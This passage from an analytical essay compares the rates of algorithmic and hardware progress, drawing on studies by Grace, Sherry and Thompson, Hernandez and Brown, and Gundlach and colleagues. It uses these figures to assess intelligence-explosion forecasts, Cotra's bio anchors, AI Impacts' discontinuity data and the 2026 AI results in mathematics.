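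Some of the similarity that puzzled Hanson is probably a selection effect. He thought the rates of improvement in algorithms and hardware were well within a factor of two of each other, and cited quotations about particular problems. In one quotation, sparse linear systems (equations in which most of the coefficients are zero) had improved by four orders of magnitude from hardware and six from software over 25 years, a ratio of 1.5. In the same quotation, simulations of many bodies attracting each other had improved by seven orders from hardware and ten from software over thirty years, a ratio of 1.4. As with Grötschel's production plan, people probably quoted these problems because software had done well on them.

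Improvement in serial hardware, which does one thing after another, had recently slowed, while parallel hardware was still improving as fast as before. If Hanson's preferred explanation is right, progress in serial algorithms should slow too, and parallel algorithms should keep improving at their earlier rate. When progress in parallel hardware eventually slows, progress in parallel algorithms should slow by a comparable amount.

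Linear programming fits the first prediction fairly well. Bixby's figures show little improvement from 2004 to 2011, just after serial hardware began to slow. More recently, progress has come from a method that suits GPUs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites the effective use of GPUs for linear programs as a reason to think progress is continuing. Neural networks, which run on extremely parallel hardware, have also improved quickly.

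Progress on other serial programs did not slow as predicted. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies and concludes that optimization algorithms kept advancing rapidly after hardware gains had stalled. SAT solvers improved greatly in 2019 and 2020. Between 2013 and 2021, software improvements gave Stockfish the equivalent of five doublings in hardware speed, while home computers gained three. It's also hard to credit hardware alone for progress in neural networks, because funding and the number of researchers grew rapidly in the same years. The prediction about parallel hardware can't be tested until progress in that hardware slows substantially.

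Hanson also argued that if faster machines produce better algorithms more or less automatically, after a short delay, a government should subsidize hardware research first. PCAST had used similar figures to argue against a costly race for the fastest supercomputer. The ratio alone can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show whether one kind of progress causes the other.

### 113 families of textbook algorithms

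Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid hand-picked examples by starting from 57 textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each containing the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They then traced the improvements in each family through 1,137 research papers.

They considered only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer, and counted an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case complexity. Worst-case complexity describes how the number of steps grows with the problem size, *n*, on the least favorable input. If the best existing algorithm needs about *n*² steps and a new one needs about *n* log *n*, the gain is about 100-fold at a thousand items and 50,000-fold at a million.

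Almost half of the families had improved little or not at all, but 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, in cases where an early method took exponential time and a later one did not.

| Problem size | Yearly improvement of the median family | Ratio, if hardware doubles every two years | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 0.2 | 18% |
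| One million | 15% | 0.4 | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 0.7 | 43% |

The last column uses actual processor performance from 1978 to 2017. Grace's range fits the median algorithm family only for very large problems, and that family improved more than hardware only once problems reached about a trillion items.

Progress was also much less smooth than Grace's report suggests. The average family had fewer than 1.5 improvements after its first algorithm, and these tended to be large. Hernandez and Brown (2020) note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that solver records look smoother partly because they combine many problems of different difficulty. Progress slowed too. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the families then known, but they improved a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest this happened because some algorithms were already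 optimal, the easy improvements were gone, or researchers had moved to approximate methods.

These results do not contradict the same-machine tests, because an algorithm can count as an improvement by one method and not by the other. Clause learning transformed SAT solving, but it would not count as an improvement under Sherry and Thompson's rule because the worst formulas still take exponential time. The industrial formulas that people want to solve are rarely that hard.

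The ellipsoid method, by contrast, was an enormous advance in worst-case complexity but not in practice. In 1979 it became the first linear programming algorithm guaranteed to avoid exponential time, a guarantee the standard simplex method lacks. Yet *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reports that nobody has produced an implementation that performs satisfactorily, despite serious attempts, and solvers kept using the simplex method.

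Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) reached a conclusion more favorable to hardware in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement. If software supplied all the rest, the ratio of software's contribution to hardware's would be between about 0.06 and 1. The ratio would be lower if better data also helped, as better observations have helped weather forecasters.

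But they compared performance with computing power across a historical record in which newer programs usually ran on faster machines. If hardware and software improve together, a statistical fit can attribute gains from software to hardware. Testing old and new programs on the same machine avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how much the old program would have improved with more computing power.

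### A faster Fourier transform

An algorithm can also improve by Sherry and Thompson's measure without speeding up any real program. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), by contrast, is an improvement that phones and MRI scanners now depend on. It computes the discrete Fourier transform, which converts *n* samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of *n* frequencies. The obvious calculation takes about *n*² steps. The FFT, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n*, which is about 50,000 times fewer for a million samples.

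On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by AI, whose step count grows more slowly than the FFT's. It needs on the order of *n* (log *n*)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 10⁻¹³, according to Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*. For a million samples, log *n* is about 20, so the FFT needs about 20 million steps. By the new formula, the algorithm would save three parts in ten trillion, a tiny fraction of one step. Cook called the result amazing and also of "absolutely no practical value, for now".

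The release included a similar algorithm for multiplying whole numbers, with ε = 2⁻¹⁸² in its first version. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, nevertheless considers the theoretical gap enormous. The improvements since 1971 leading up to the previous best method, which Harvey helped find, had sped up multiplication by less than a factor of log log *n*. Any fixed positive power of log *n*, however small, eventually exceeds that, though only for numbers far too long for any computer to store.

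On 24 November OpenAI published a much larger improvement for the Fourier transform. The company proved that about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough and that no method can do substantially better, at least in a standard model that counts only weighted sums of two values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that even a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four to five on a million samples. The real saving would probably be much smaller or nonexistent, because the formula omits a constant factor of unknown size. The model also leaves out moving data through memory, which takes most of the time in a real FFT.

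Sherry and Thompson's method leaves out constants, though, so the November algorithm would count as a 4.5-fold improvement at a million samples and a 5.5-fold one at a billion. To test whether this matters, they reconstructed the number of steps with the constants included for 65 percent of the families, and the improvements were almost the same size. They also warned that algorithms with large constants may be the ones whose steps nobody has counted, and cited fast matrix multiplication methods that nobody uses because the constants are huge.

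In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to use the October Fourier algorithm soon, but thinks some of the ideas in OpenAI's release will eventually have practical value, once people understand them. A survey of complexity would count the whole gain immediately, even though a survey of speed would show no gain until the ideas were useful in practice.

### Training a neural network with less computing

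Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to train a network as accurate as AlexNet, the ImageNet winner of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every fifteen months. Hardware that doubled every two years would have improved elevenfold over the same period, so algorithmic efficiency doubled 1.6 times as often. The 44-fold figure excludes AlexNet's own advance because the measurement starts from the accuracy AlexNet had just reached.

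Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of nine months for image recognition, which gives a ratio of 2.7. The estimate comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), who fitted a statistical model to many published vision systems instead of following one level of accuracy.

For language, Ho and colleagues analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate that the computing needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate gives a ratio of software to hardware progress of 2.9, and the interval gives a range of 1.7 to 5.3. Even the low end is well above Grace's range.

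However, these ratios compare software only with improvements in chips, and AI companies also bought far more chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, note that on Ho and colleagues' figures, the computing used for training rose by seven orders of magnitude while algorithms became about 22,000 times (4.3 orders of magnitude) more efficient. The ratio of software progress to growth in the computing used is therefore only 0.6.

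| Estimate for language models | Gain from software | Ratio to hardware doubling every two years | Ratio to growth in computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large training runs | 3,360-fold | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 20-fold | 0.9 | – |

(For the middle column, the table uses Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 32-fold for a decade of Moore's law.)

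The middle column is the relevant one for a company with a fixed budget, which gains from cheaper chips and better software. To explain why AI improved so much, we need the last column, which also counts the extra chips. Grace's report mixed the two measures, because chess testers used ordinary home computers but record-setting factorizations used whatever machines people could gather.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives software an even smaller role. Computing for the leading models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold, a ratio of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale. The 7.5-fold figure excludes companies' private methods. Developers differed by up to 61-fold in the computing they needed to reach a given ability, so the rate of progress depends heavily on whose software we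 measure.

Recent estimates for the whole field disagree just as much. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Training runs grew about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.5. The cost of using a model of fixed ability has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes part of that to cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. Without the effect of cheaper hardware, the gain from algorithms is close to Ho and colleagues' rate.

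### Gains that grow with the machine

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions that had made language models 22,000 times more efficient. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured advantage with all the components together was only 7.9-fold.

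They then trained both types at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance both had to reach. This growth follows from how errors shrink with more training. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for the old design and *C*^(−*b*) for the new one, where *C* is the computing used and *b* is larger than *a*. To match a new network trained with computing *C*, the old design needs computing proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a*), so the advantage grows with *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1). With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.13, a training run a thousand times larger makes the advantage eight times larger, with no change to either design.

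In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to training runs of about 10²² operations, the level that the trend for notable models had reached in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, a better balance between network size and the amount of training data adds 3.7-fold, and everything else contributes 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the progress comes from the first two improvements, which both matter more in larger runs. In small runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law provides in ten years.

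The largest networks in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352 is a long extrapolation. It depends heavily on how much LSTMs improve with size, and more careful tuning might have helped them. The study also covers inventions only through 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and the faster pretraining progress of 2026. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Better training data or a flaw in the earlier estimate might explain some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument that Ho and colleagues' method overstates progress about tenfold, because newer models also tend to be larger.

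When the gain from better software depends on the size of the machine, even perfect measurements don't give a single correct ratio of software to hardware progress, because the ratio depends on which change is counted first. For example, a new design might be worth 8 times more computing on a small machine and 64 times more on a machine a thousand times larger. Moving from the old design on the small machine to the new design on the large one would then be worth 64,000 times more computing. If we change the software first, it contributes a factor of 8 and the hardware contributes 8,000, so the ratio of their logarithms is 0.2. If we change the hardware first, it contributes 1,000 and the software contributes 64, so the ratio is 0.6.

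The choice of reference program causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that also use mixture of experts, an improvement that activates only part of the network at a time. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

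Grace's subtraction resembles the method economists use when they credit technology with the growth that labor and capital can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this is the wrong model for AI because it assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. In the paper's extreme alternative, better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough computing to make use of them. If computing stopped growing in that model, ability would eventually level off, however many new algorithms researchers found.

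## What was inferred about the speed of future AI progress

Grace gave only one timescale for an intelligence explosion, half a year to five years, and it applied only if algorithms reliably become twice as good in that time.

This inference equates an intelligence explosion with a single doubling, but most people use the phrase to mean something much larger. A thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, or five to fifty years at a constant pace, and would take less time only if the doublings got shorter. Grace had cautioned that AI could speed up progress, so the range summarizes what human researchers had achieved and is a poor guide to what would happen once AI replaced them.

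Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks whether successive doublings would take less time. A smarter AI is better at finding improvements, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. To answer the question, he relied heavily on human evolution. Human brains are only three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet people can do science. He took this as evidence that the returns to greater intelligence do not fall steeply near the human level.

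AI Impacts replied in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that evolution had not been selecting for science. If it had been, an ape with a chimpanzee-sized brain might have become only a slightly worse scientist than a human. People may also owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. Software has the advantage that people have measured its progress directly, but Grace had little data on the research effort behind it.

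### Returns to research effort

Later researchers tried to fill that gap. Suppose a program's efficiency is proportional to *R*^*r*, where *R* is all the research done on it so far. Doubling the efficiency then takes twice as much total research if *r* is 1, and four times as much if *r* is 0.5.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. When its software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many copies can run, and research goes twice as fast. But each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

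| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Software progress speeds up without new hardware if *r* is above 1, but slows down even with AI doing all the work if *r* is below 1.

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated *r* for several kinds of software, including some that Grace had covered. Their central estimates were below 1 for the chess engine Stockfish and above 1 for SAT solvers and computer vision, but they were too uncertain to establish whether software progress could sustain itself.

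Better records of effort would still leave some uncertainty, because *r* also depends on how people measure efficiency. In Koch and colleagues' tests of integer programming solvers, raising the time limit from one hour to 24 increased the measured speedup from 37-fold to 335-fold, or from 5.2 doublings to 8.4. For the same amount of research, the longer limit would raise an estimate of *r* from 0.8 to about 1.3.

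AI already does part of AI research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. That gain is much smaller than eightfold because writing code is only part of the work. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, lists Kwa's analysis in its *Notes*.

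### Hanson's doubt about self-improving software

The formula counts only researchers as an input to research and leaves out the computers that AI researchers need for their experiments. Hanson suspected that people find better algorithms because they have faster computers. If so, a program that rewrites itself on fixed hardware would soon run out of ideas it had enough computing power to test. He concluded on Overcoming Bias that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains.

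Training experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support Hanson, since the largest gains from better designs appeared only in large training runs. But his argument applies to an explosion driven by software alone. AI companies have been adding computing power every year, and his argument gives little reason to expect slow progress while they continue. It also doesn't show how much better software could get on existing computers, which are far more powerful than those of 2013.

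### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Grace found that most algorithms improve in small, frequent steps. If AI does too, a slightly less capable system should precede any very capable one. Christiano expected AI to develop roughly this way, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt change.

Their dispute over AlphaGo was partly about which scale to use. A more general problem is that one quantity can improve smoothly while the abilities people care about appear at unexpected times. Yudkowsky returned to this problem in November 2026, after OpenAI published a graph of how well its models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph's scale.

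In late 2021, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in mid-2025, as djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, which makes it modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though both thought it unlikely. Christiano had also given only a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by then, and neither company's system solved the last problem in 2025.

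### AI Impacts' search for jumps

Grace later led AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a much broader study of whether technologies improve smoothly. Its researchers collected records of 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented, then subtracted the years that had passed since the previous record. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units, grows by two units a year, and five years later reaches 800. The gain of 200 units represents 100 years of progress, so the record came 95 years early. They counted anything more than ten years early as a discontinuity and anything more than 100 years early as a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough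 that the new record plainly departed from it.

Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century of progress. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor found in 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps.

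| | All jumps over ten years | Robust jumps over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 12 |

(One event can cause a jump in several trends, which is why ten events account for fourteen jumps.)

On average, each trend had a robust jump of more than a century's progress about once every thousand years. At that rate, a single measure has about a 2 percent chance of such a jump in twenty years. The researchers describe this as a loose upper bound, because they chose trends that they suspected of containing jumps, and the true rate for technology in general is probably lower. But they followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

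In its separate article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump in AI was more likely than the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies. It added that an intelligence explosion need not involve a jump, since each step could be only slightly faster than the last. It doubted that the feedback driving such an explosion would be unusually strong, because most feedback loops do not go far, but said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. The estimates of *r* above 1 provide some evidence of this kind, though it is shaky.

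The base rate is also hard to apply to AI because it measures jumps in years of ordinary progress. For a building record that grows by a meter a year, a ten-year jump is ten extra meters. If the efficiency of AI training triples every year, a ten-year jump is a 59,000-fold gain on top of the ordinary trend. A hundredfold leap would be worth only about four years of progress, so it could happen without being counted as a ten-year jump. Neither AlexNet nor any chess engine in the study was ten years ahead of trend, but this is weaker evidence against large, sudden gains than it may seem.

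How early an advance appears also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates toward a limit.

Changes in the rate of progress may be more relevant to AI than single jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those, a change coincided with a jump. The maximum temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after the discovery of 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If this pattern holds in AI, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterward, and extending the old trend from the new level would underestimate that progress.

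### From Grace's survey to a forecast for the 2050s

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), one of the most influential AI forecasts, also used Grace's figures, though only secondhand. It estimated when people could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI's guide to the model, it treats computing power as a key bottleneck. Cotra estimated how much computing the training would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then how soon larger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make the training possible.

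Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's section on algorithms at length. Cotra had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component of the model, and relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's estimate for AlexNet. Cotra chose not to examine Grace's survey in detail because it mostly predated deep learning and was hard to convert into halving times. Christiano, a technical adviser to the project, estimated a halving time of 13 to 36 months from his own knowledge of the survey.

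Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, expecting the computing needed for transformative AI to fall more slowly than the computing needed for a narrow benchmark, which researchers can work on directly. Grace had given a similar warning about well-defined measures.

| Source of the estimate | Time to halve the computing needed | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
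| Slow end of Christiano's conversion | 36 months | 1.3-fold |
| Cotra's forecast | about 32 months | 1.3-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Fast end of Christiano's conversion | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Later estimate that Astral Codex Ten uses | 7.6 months | 3.0-fold |

The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Cotra forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Astral Codex Ten it grew 10.7-fold. About three quarters of the shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Even the fastest figure from Grace's survey would have raised the forecast only to about 5.3-fold. The estimate that algorithms improved threefold a year is uncertain, but Gundlach and colleagues' lower estimate is still a little over twofold.

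These errors greatly affect forecast dates. Cotra's median forecast was in the 2050s. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which accounted for AI speeding up research, gave 2043, but it gives 2030 with the newer growth rates.

Astral Codex Ten blames the error on the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks because more improvements remain to be found. Similarly, in Grace's survey, solving times for industrial and handcrafted SAT formulas had fallen fastest for the hardest formulas. A forecaster who noticed this might have shortened the halving time for a task at the limit of AI's abilities. But the evidence was ambiguous in 2020, and Cotra wrote that some readers would prefer to adjust downward.

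Critics raised the problem before the outcome was clear. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that Cotra had entered it as a single value rather than a range. A range wide enough to include a halving of the required compute every seven or eight months would have given more weight to early dates, to which Cotra's sensitivity analysis assigned less than a 10 percent chance.

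Yudkowsky distrusted the method because he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten concludes that this hasn't happened and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends, though Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. The 7.6-month figure also falls near the fast end of Grace's range of half a year to five years. Grace's broad range has therefore held up better than the later forecast that used the same data.

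### OpenAI's pretraining curve

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage of training called pretraining. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well it predicts, and is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

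AI Impacts' method would probably not count this as a discontinuity. Nine months of progress at the new rate equals a little over five years at the old rate, which puts OpenAI between four and five years ahead of the earlier trend. The fall was also spread over several models. The slope did change, though, and a forecaster who relied on the smoothness of the curve up to 2025 would have missed that change.

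The size of the change is open to doubt. The sample of code was small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz thought this unlikely. Loss also measures only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and explained that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

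Two broader indices of ability, the ECI and the MCI, show no matching change in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

If the change is real, AI-assisted research is one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary one, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then combined the human research accumulated in that time with larger training runs. If so, most of the fast fall was delayed from earlier years, and the pace will not last. This explanation would also fit Hanson's theory, because many of the ideas would have helped only once OpenAI used more computing power.

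Earlier accelerations also have explanations that require no feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist notes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that progress at Anthropic did the same in late 2025. A feedback loop should keep accelerating progress, but each company sped up once and then progressed steadily. Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later.

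Extrapolations of benchmark results can also greatly overstate what AI does in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Grace's warning that well-defined measures overstate useful progress therefore still applies, even though trying to allow for it made Cotra's forecast worse.

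### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematics shows a clearer break from the earlier pace of progress. djbinder ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. An Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved one of the 32, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

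At the average pace of those 34 years, the same 32 results would have taken until the late 2050s or later. If we treat the six months as one occasion, the jump is more than thirty years, well above AI Impacts' threshold of ten. However, djbinder devised the measure after the wave had begun, and someone looking for a break can usually find a measure that shows one. Even at the best earlier pace, four problems a year, 32 would have taken eight years.

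Selection is less of a problem in djbinder's ranking than in a list of successes, because the 68 problems that remained open stay in the total. By contrast, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained results on 372 of about 4,000 problems that the company had posed to its model, and some of those results settled only special cases. Anyone who saw just the released papers would not know that the model had produced nothing on about nine out of ten problems.

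The sudden rise in the number of famous problems solved is the hardest 2026 result to reconcile with the idea that smooth past progress rules out abrupt change. Models had improved for years with almost no effect on that number, until they became good enough to solve many of the problems at once. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in a similar way in 1919. Airplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but this didn't affect the record until one could cross the ocean without stopping.

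The mathematical results provide less evidence about a feedback loop, which would require them to speed up AI research itself. In October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372.
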